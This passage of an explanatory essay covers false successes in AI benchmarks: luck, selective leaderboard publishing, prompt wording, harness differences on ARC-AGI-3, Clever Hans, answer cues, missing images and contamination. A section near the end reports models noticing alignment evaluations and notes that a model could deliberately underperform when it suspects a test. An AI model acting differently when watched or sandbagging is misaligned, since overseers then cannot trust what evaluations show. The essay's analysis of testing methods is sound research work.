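So a rare success can be more than a blind guess. A model that solves the five-step problem once in 400 tries may have put together five steps that it half knows. Its success is still a chance pass and doesn't support the claim that the model can solve such problems, but it does suggest the model has part of what it needs.

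A threshold for capability has to be well above the rate that guessing would achieve. A threshold of 12.5% makes sense for problems with so many possible answers that a guess is almost never right. But a guesser would pass 25% of the examiner's four-option questions and count as capable, and Kenny, who guessed at the spelling of "seize" and got it right half the time, would count as able to spell it. The threshold also depends on the use, since one success in eight may be enough for a programmer with automatic tests but is far too low for a company that issues refunds.

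### Why the best of many scores is usually too high

Selecting the best result can make a score misleading even when nobody means to hide anything. Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts on a test of 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly with any of the prompts, the scores will still differ by luck, and the highest of the twenty will be about 78% on average. When the developer runs the winning prompt again, it will score about 70%.

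Every score is partly ability and partly luck, so picking the highest score tends to select for good luck as well as ability. The luck does not carry over to the next test, so the next score is usually closer to the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The model appears to have got worse, although nothing about it has changed. The same thing happens to the best of many models or competition entries, and the effect is larger with more candidates and shorter tests.

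If some prompts really are better than others, part of the winning prompt's lead will last, and testing that prompt on new questions shows how much. A tester who wants to measure the model's general performance, rather than its performance with the best prompt, can average its scores over several wordings.

The best-known study of this problem in AI testing is about Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including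 the separate ranking for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. They found none from university laboratories.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could rank between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would gain four places by luck alone. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

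They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Luck and quality are hard to separate here because users may really have preferred one version. Simulations in the paper confirm that the best score rises with the number of versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

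The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not work out how much Meta gained, if anything. The test with identical copies does not depend on their affiliation or on Meta's scores, and it shows that a company can climb the ranking without improving its model if it may enter more than once and choose which result to publish. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

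### Luck between training runs

Chance also affects a model before anyone tests it. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two models with the same design and data can turn out differently if their seeds differ.

Large models are so expensive to train that developers seldom repeat a run to see how differently it might turn out. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated runs with small models in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. At each of several sizes, they trained 250 models to count from one number to another and 200 models to add, changing only the seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than any in the training data. For counting, the training sequences had lengths of up to 30, and the test sequences had a length of 60.

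At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one with very high scores and one with very low scores, so an average would have described neither. The clusters could also explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have seen as models grow. Developers usually train one model of each size, and if the smaller one lands in the low cluster and the next one in the high cluster, an ability seems to appear suddenly. In the addition task, once the models were large enough for any of them to succeed, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size.

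Within a certain range of widths, wider models were less likely to learn to count, but those that did learn counted better. A developer with only one model of each size could easily have concluded that larger models count worse.

Zhao and colleagues also found separate clusters in language models' scores on the MMLU benchmark. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 20 repeats for each mixture. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model, so it is not known how much this kind of luck affects the largest systems.

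A model from the high cluster can count to the end of a long sequence, so its passes are genuine. It was lucky in its training, like the model with the accidental textbook. Its passes become false successes only when someone takes them as evidence that the training recipe reliably produces models that can count. Another laboratory could follow the same recipe and get a model that can't.

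## Passes that depend on wording, format or test setup

Rerunning a probe exposes luck, but a system can pass every rerun and still fail when the same request is made in a slightly different way. Suppose a tester has four wordings of one question. System A answers correctly half the time under each wording. System B always answers correctly under two of the wordings and never under the other two, so both systems average 50%. If the tester picks one wording at random and runs it ten times, A will pass all ten about once in a thousand such tests, while B will do so in half of them. B's perfect record is a framing-dependent pass. It will continue if the tester reuses that wording, but it doesn't indicate how B will do under another.

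Rerunning a test with the same wording doesn't show whether a pass depends on that wording. A tester might think it equally likely that a system can handle every wording or only half of them. A pass on one wording should raise her confidence that it can handle every wording to 67%, and a thousand more passes on that wording should leave it there. One pass on each of five different wordings would raise it to 97%. She therefore needs variants, which are changed versions of a probe that anyone with the ability should handle equally well. Much of the disagreement about the experiments below is about whether a particular change fits that description.

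### Layout and rigid scoring

Changing only the layout of a prompt can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues kept the content of each prompt the same and changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. One version might have the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", and another "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER". On one task, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B differed by 76 percentage points between formats. Using larger models or more worked examples did not eliminate the problem, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

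The 76-point gap is an extreme case. Comparing the best format with the worst exaggerates the effect of format, because picking the highest and lowest scores partly picks luck, as does picking the best of twenty prompts. But luck alone can't produce a gap that large.

Those models are now outdated, and a later paper attributes much of the variation between prompts to scoring methods. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They criticize two common ways of scoring. With rigid matching, a program looks for one exact string, and may reject "cardiac arrest" because the answer key has "heart stopped". With likelihood scoring, the tester takes whichever option the model gives the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. If a prompt makes the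 model likely to begin with "The correct option is", the probabilities of the bare letters A to D at that point are all tiny, and their order may mean little. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was right in substance, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models was steadier.

Some failures under a second wording are therefore false failures, like the "96.12" that the CORE-Bench scorer rejected. But a model acting as judge can be too generous, which would hide real differences along with the false ones. The reply also covers only cases where the scorer rejected a right answer, so it doesn't apply to experiments in which the model gives the wrong number.

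### The same problem with other names and numbers

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of the school word problems in GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generating 50 versions of each. All versions of a problem need the same reasoning, so a model that can solve one should do just as well on the others. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers also added remarks that sound relevant but aren't, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. This cut accuracy by as much as 65%.

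Either change may make a problem harder. New numbers can make the arithmetic more difficult, and a remark about small kiwis may lead even a careful reader to think the questioner wants them left out. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, add that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models. They read its data as showing that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handle the new versions well.

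The researchers' "Alice in Wonderland" puzzle, first released in May 2024, gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and two sisters, her brother has three sisters. The researchers wanted to change the puzzle in a way that nobody could say made it harder, so they made four versions that differ only in the numbers, none above seven. They ran each version at least 30 times with each of several instructions, such as to think carefully or to reply with only the number.

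OpenAI's GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and another wrong nearly every time, in 60 runs of each. It averaged 48% across all four versions. If its true rate had been 48% on every version, the chance of five or fewer right answers in 60 runs would have been less than one in a billion, so sampling can't explain the difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, with similar swings between versions. Most other models stayed well below 40%, and some never gave a right answer.

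To look for simpler explanations, the researchers changed only the final question. Models that had failed the puzzle could usually work out how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The number of girls equals the answer to the original puzzle and takes the same addition to find. So the models could read the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl. It seems they could not reliably see the family from the brother's side.

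Ambiguity in the puzzle can't explain why a model succeeds with one set of numbers and fails with another. Alice's brother might have half-sisters, which would leave the puzzle without a certain answer, but that is equally possible whatever the numbers are. Rigid scoring doesn't explain the difference either. The models put their answers in the form that the scoring program needed, and on the versions they failed, their most common answer was a wrong number. The program sometimes gave credit to weaker models when several mistakes happened to lead to the correct number, so the researchers went through these answers by hand and marked them wrong.

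Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the puzzle, solved it nearly every time but did badly on a similar puzzle with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. These models got a puzzle about male and female friends that had the same structure, plus an extra sentence to remove any ambiguity. The table shows their average scores on this puzzle alongside their scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced high-school mathematics.

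| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models still did much better than others. Across three puzzles of this family, even very large models without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged well below 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and their scores varied little, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had trained on similar puzzles.

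DeepSeek-R1's 97.3% is still evidence that it can solve competition-style problems in their usual form. Its 58.8% on the puzzle shows that a model that solves hard problems won't necessarily solve every easier one. It is unclear how often such failures occur, since Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tried too few kinds of puzzle, and this family may happen to be unusually hard for language models. The steady improvement from GPT-4 to o3-mini suggests that the leading models of late 2026 would have little trouble with puzzles of this size.

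### Likely answers and unlikely ones

A tester can also keep the task the same and change only how ordinary the right answer is. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Anyone who can undo the shift can do it for any text, sensible or not.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences in a simple cipher to decode. It got 51% right when the hidden sentence was a likely one in English and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

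The researchers had predicted such a difference from the way developers train language models. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word of text from the internet. They reasoned that the model would still tend to favour likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a similar wrong one by five to one. If the right word is also ten times as common in ordinary text as the wrong one, the combined odds are 50 to 1, and the model will nearly always choose it. If it is ten times rarer, the odds are 5 to 10, and the model will choose it only a third of the time, even though it has decoded the letters equally well in both cases.

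McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks and found robust evidence that accuracy depends on how likely the output and input text are. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of likely sentences right and 11% of unlikely ones.

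GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. It translated English into the best-known form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, compared with 23% for a rare form. It did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at a similar formula with no everyday use. Testing only the temperature formula would have overstated GPT-4's general skill in arithmetic.

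GPT-4 could not have decoded whole sentences correctly by chance, so it must have worked out much of the text from the coded letters and filled in the rest from its knowledge of English. Its passes are evidence that it could often decode ordinary English, but not that it could apply the cipher's rule to any text, which is what a person decoding a password or a list of surnames would need.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly do not claim that models can't do the harder ones. They prompted the models only for the answer, and note that having a model reason in steps can raise its accuracy substantially. Later in 2024, the same group tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better in many cases but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. An agent that can run code can more easily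 undo the shift with a short program, which will work equally well on rare and common words.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

With agents, framing includes the software that controls what the model can see and remember. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model scored 70.3% in the organizers' standard setup.

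The games come without instructions. A player makes a move, sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and does not publish the games it uses for official scores. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model that finishes every game but wastes many actions can't reach 100%.

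The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup the model writes notes and chooses which to carry from move to move. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, these preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

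Before that, the company had criticized the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, traced much of the poor performance to the testing software. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

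OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then found a similar effect in its own tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard run. In the adapted setup at maximum reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

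ARC Prize takes each score from a single run instead of averaging several, so a difference of a point or two may be luck, but the gap between the standard and adapted setups is not. GPT-6 Astra ran at six levels of reasoning effort, and its lowest adapted score was far above its highest standard score. That adapted score, 96.7%, came from the run with reasoning effort set to none. It was 34 points higher than the score from the standard run at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

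A high score with an adapted setup may reflect the skill of the people who built it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted setup and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% was a false success if taken as evidence that Opus 4.6 could learn new games, because the strategies built into the setup did not carry over.

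OpenAI's two settings are a different kind of help, because they contain nothing about any particular game. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and trains its models to work with them. A person who forgot all her thoughts after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't learn games. The 100% score is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind with OpenAI's memory features. The standard setup partly masks that ability.

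The 70.3% is also informative, because it measures how well the model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down and do without the rest. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and a company that runs the model in its own plain software may get results closer to the lower figure. The 70.3% counts against any claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn such games equally well whatever software surrounds it.

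The choice of setup affects which model looks best. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard setup, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably from an adapted setup, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that it used a standardized approach to keep comparisons fair.

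That is a good reason to keep the standard setup for comparing models, as long as nobody mixes the two kinds of score. Many news reports mixed them. The Next Web admits that it compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% from the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. When both scores come from the standard setup, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where the model could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize does not count even a nearly perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people want such a system to do.

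### Signs that a task is a test

A prompt may also contain signs that someone is testing the model, such as exam-style instructions or an implausibly tidy scenario. These signs also count as framing, because a person who can do a task can do it whether or not it looks like an exam.

In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), Nisar Ahmed and colleagues studied how test-like wording affects GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. In six scenarios they kept the task the same and phrased the prompt either like a test or like a real request. The test-like phrasing made the model's written reasoning longer, by hundreds of characters and sometimes more than a thousand, and the model more often ignored an instruction to give only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. A scoring method that rewarded visible working could therefore have shown an improvement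 when only the presentation had changed. The study covers one model, so it can't show how large the effect is in others.

Signs that a test is under way may matter more when the test is about conduct. Most people check their mirrors more often in a driving test than on the way to work, so an examiner who sees careful driving learns that they can drive carefully, but not whether they usually do. Alignment evaluations have the same problem. They test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance by giving it a chance to cheat.

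The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure doesn't show that suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. But at that rate, a hundred runs would include only about four in which the model didn't suspect a test, too few to show how it behaves without that suspicion. Rerunning the test doesn't help either, and rewording it helps only if the new wording removes the signs of a test. While those signs remain, a good result supports the claim that the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

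Whether that is enough depends on how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use. If it nearly always does, the test conditions resemble real ones. If it seldom does, the testers have measured its behaviour under a framing that users will seldom reproduce. Skill tests can have the opposite error, because a model that deliberately underperforms when it suspects a test would produce a false failure.

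## Passes that come from cues, memory or faulty scoring

Some false successes survive both reruns and rewording. Suppose the author of a multiple-choice exam tends to make the right option the longest one. A student who always picks the longest option will do well even if she retakes the exam many times or the examiner rewords the questions. More testing would measure her score more precisely without showing whether she knows the material. To catch her, the examiner has to change the length of the options, which he won't think to do unless he suspects that length matters.

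### Clever Hans

The best-known case of this kind is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and he seemed to add, read, tell the time and recognize musical notes. When asked for the date of the following Friday if the eighth of the month was a Tuesday, he could answer with eleven taps. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, concluded that there was no trickery. Hans also answered other questioners, which made fraud by his owner unlikely.

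In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance. He first varied whether anyone present knew the answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31. With numbers printed on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so fatigue or stubbornness could not explain the difference.

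Von Osten already had an explanation for such failures, which was that Hans could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. This meant that no failure of this kind could count as evidence against Hans's ability.

Pfungst then used blinders to find out whether Hans was relying on his eyes. With large blinders, Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were much less clear, because in 39 of 108 nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, and several observers concluded that he needed no visual signal.

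Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners. They leaned forward to watch the horse's foot, then jerked their heads up slightly, without knowing it, when the taps reached the number they expected. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got the answer 14.

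Hans had an unusual ability to react to movements that human onlookers missed even when looking for them. His passes were false successes only as evidence that he could do arithmetic, read and so on. New questions and subjects did not expose the mistake, because anyone who knew the answer and could work with the horse gave him the signal along with the question.

### Word cues in older language tests

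The wording of a written test can give away answers, just as a questioner's behavior can. Two studies from 2019 showed this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT is long obsolete, but researchers still use the studies' methods.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test that gives a system a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions. The system has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The best of BERT's 20 runs scored 77%, three points below people without training, and the median was 71%.

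Correct assumptions contained the word "not" more often than wrong ones. In 64% of items, only one of the two assumptions had the word, and picking that one was right 61% of the time. Following this rule and guessing on the other items would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT had also picked up other cues. When Niven and Kao removed the claims and reasons, so that there was no argument left to understand, BERT's best run still reached 71%.

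They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim reversed, which makes the other assumption the right one. For example, the reversed claim that Google is a harmful monopoly needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that ignores the claim will choose the same assumption in both copies and get one right, so it scores 50%. BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments.

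The other study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tested whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A system can get this right with a crude rule that accepts the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". The study found that a standard training set contained 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that broke it. A model that learned the rule would be right on 89% of the examples where it applied, so training would do little to replace it with a better one.

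They built a test named HANS, with thousands of sentence pairs for which this rule or a narrower version of it fails. Four models, including BERT, had done well on the usual test, but they mostly scored below 10% on these pairs. A system that merely lacked the ability would be right about half the time by chance, so a score near zero is more informative than a score of 50%. These models consistently gave the wrong answers that following the rule would produce, and they were nearly always right on pairs where the rule worked. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

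### Predicting people's choices without the instructions

A recent dispute about a model named Centaur also involves removing what the task requires. Centaur predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Its makers trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. In 2025 they reported in *Nature* that it could also predict the behavior of people, and behavior in experiments, that were not in its training data.

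Centaur receives the instructions for an experiment and a record of what a participant has seen and chosen so far. In one experiment, people press I or J to accept or reject trees for two gardens, and learn from the points they win which trees grow well in each garden. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four experiments that Centaur predicted best and changed the input in three ways. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to output J every time, or deleted everything except the participant's choices.

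A model that followed the order would have answered J throughout. (The letter in the experiment was J, although Live Science gives the order as "Please choose option A".) Centaur kept predicting people's actual choices, and it did so better than the specialized models psychologists had built for the four experiments. It also beat those models on all four when it had no instructions, and on two of the four when it had only the letters.

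The result with only the letters is the most damaging. People's choices have patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and a model can continue a pattern without using any information about the experiment. The instruction to output J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur's task is to predict a participant's choices, and the record showed that this participant plainly wasn't pressing J every time, so a psychologist given the same page might also have ignored the instruction.

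Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But it makes some use of them, because it predicted people's behavior significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs. Its high scores don't show how much it relies on the instructions, since it can outscore the specialized models without them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, told Live Science that the four experiments don't refute the wider project but shift the burden of proof.

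### Image questions without the image

Many medical and scientific benchmarks pair each question with an image, such as a chest X-ray. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six such benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. In a separate test, models from the same families confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time.

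Chance explains some of the accuracy that remains without the images. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, offers up to five options per question, so a guesser would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, still far more than guessing would explain. A model can also draw on the wording of the question, how common each disease is, and the habits of the people or programs that wrote the options. It may also have seen the question before. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that models had learned its patterns from published material, including leaked test questions.

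To test how well the questions could be answered without the images, the researchers trained a small text-only model on a public set of over 570,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On questions held back for testing, it outscored all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They started from a model released a year before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers in pre-training. Since a model can score this well without seeing the X-rays, a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a system can read them, though other models may still be able to.

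The researchers then discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score understates the model's ability to interpret images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%), so the filter would discard about half of a test even if every question required the image. The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measurements.

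On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, the same procedure lowered GPT-5.1's score only from 76.0% to 67.1%. None of the three models had correctly answered the questions behind the lower score without the images, so GPT-5.1 must have been using them. A model's results can therefore provide strong evidence that it uses images on one benchmark and hardly any on another.

The effect has not gone away. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) tested five models on questions from ten domains. At least one of the five answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. This count is lenient because five models have five chances to be right. The accuracy gained by adding the image is more useful, and it ranged from 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another. In the domain where the gain was 1 point, a good score is almost no evidence that the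 model is using the image, unlike in the domain where it was 77.

Outside testing, an upload sometimes fails and the model receives a question about an image without the image. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. It often named a disease, and its answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

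### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid because developers collect training text from the internet, where people discuss public tests and famous puzzles. Outsiders usually can't search that data for a particular question, but they can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

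An early version of this method changed the rules of familiar tasks. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes experiments by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The models did well at ordinary base-ten arithmetic and much worse in other number bases. In base eight, for example, which has no digits 8 or 9, the sum 5 + 4 is written 11. When the researchers slightly altered the starting positions of chess pieces, the models judged whether moves were legal no better than chance.

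Wu and colleagues interpret these drops as signs of memorization or of skills too closely fitted to the usual version of the task. The second interpretation is less damning, since most people who understand ordinary addition are also slower and less accurate in base eight. But people can usually work out the answer if they have enough time, and these models often couldn't.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, kept the rules the same and changed a single condition in each problem. In one problem, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Across 158 pairs of problems, OpenAI's o1 averaged 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%.

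A model might reasonably take the altered condition for a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problem was correct and that the model should follow it literally. o1's score rose to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%, so correcting supposed typos explains only a small part of the drop.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles changed to make them trivial. One original concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because every meeting changes the difference between any two colour groups by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two groups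 would have to be empty, with a difference of 0, and none of the starting differences (2, 2 and 4) is a multiple of 3. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

On 97 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the originals and 63% of the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 88% to 74%, and the older GPT-4o from 75% to 20%. In 31 of the 97 cases, GPT-4o answered incorrectly by reproducing the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

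These failures don't show that the models couldn't do easy logic. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
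| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better when the text no longer resembled the famous puzzle. Memory of the original interfered with reasoning the models could otherwise do, so some of their failures on the trivial versions were false failures. Their success on the originals is also in doubt, since a model that repeats a known solution where it doesn't fit may have solved the original by repeating it too.

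*Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) tested models on versions of the "Einstein puzzle" that changed the subject matter but kept the same logical structure. The solver uses clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" to fill in a grid of five rows and five columns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the original grid almost perfectly, but when the researchers replaced all five categories, such as pets and drinks, both models' accuracy fell to near the 20% expected from random placement. DeepSeek-R1 stayed accurate with up to two categories replaced and then got worse. Most of the GPT models' success on the original puzzle must therefore have come from familiarity with it.

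The altered puzzles date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models mostly did better on them. On the 64 puzzles in the table, o3 lost no accuracy on the trivial versions. The leading models of late 2026 may no longer make these mistakes at the old rates. Memory also cannot explain their best results, such as proofs of previously unproved theorems. Contamination still makes tests harder to interpret, though, because a leaked question can give even a capable model an easy pass.

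### New rules in invented languages

People who think language models only recombine familiar text often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this view, that a model's output depends only on surface patterns such as which words and symbols tend to occur together. The researchers described invented languages, with rules meant to require text unlike anything in the training data, to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen without giving them any examples to copy. They ran Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

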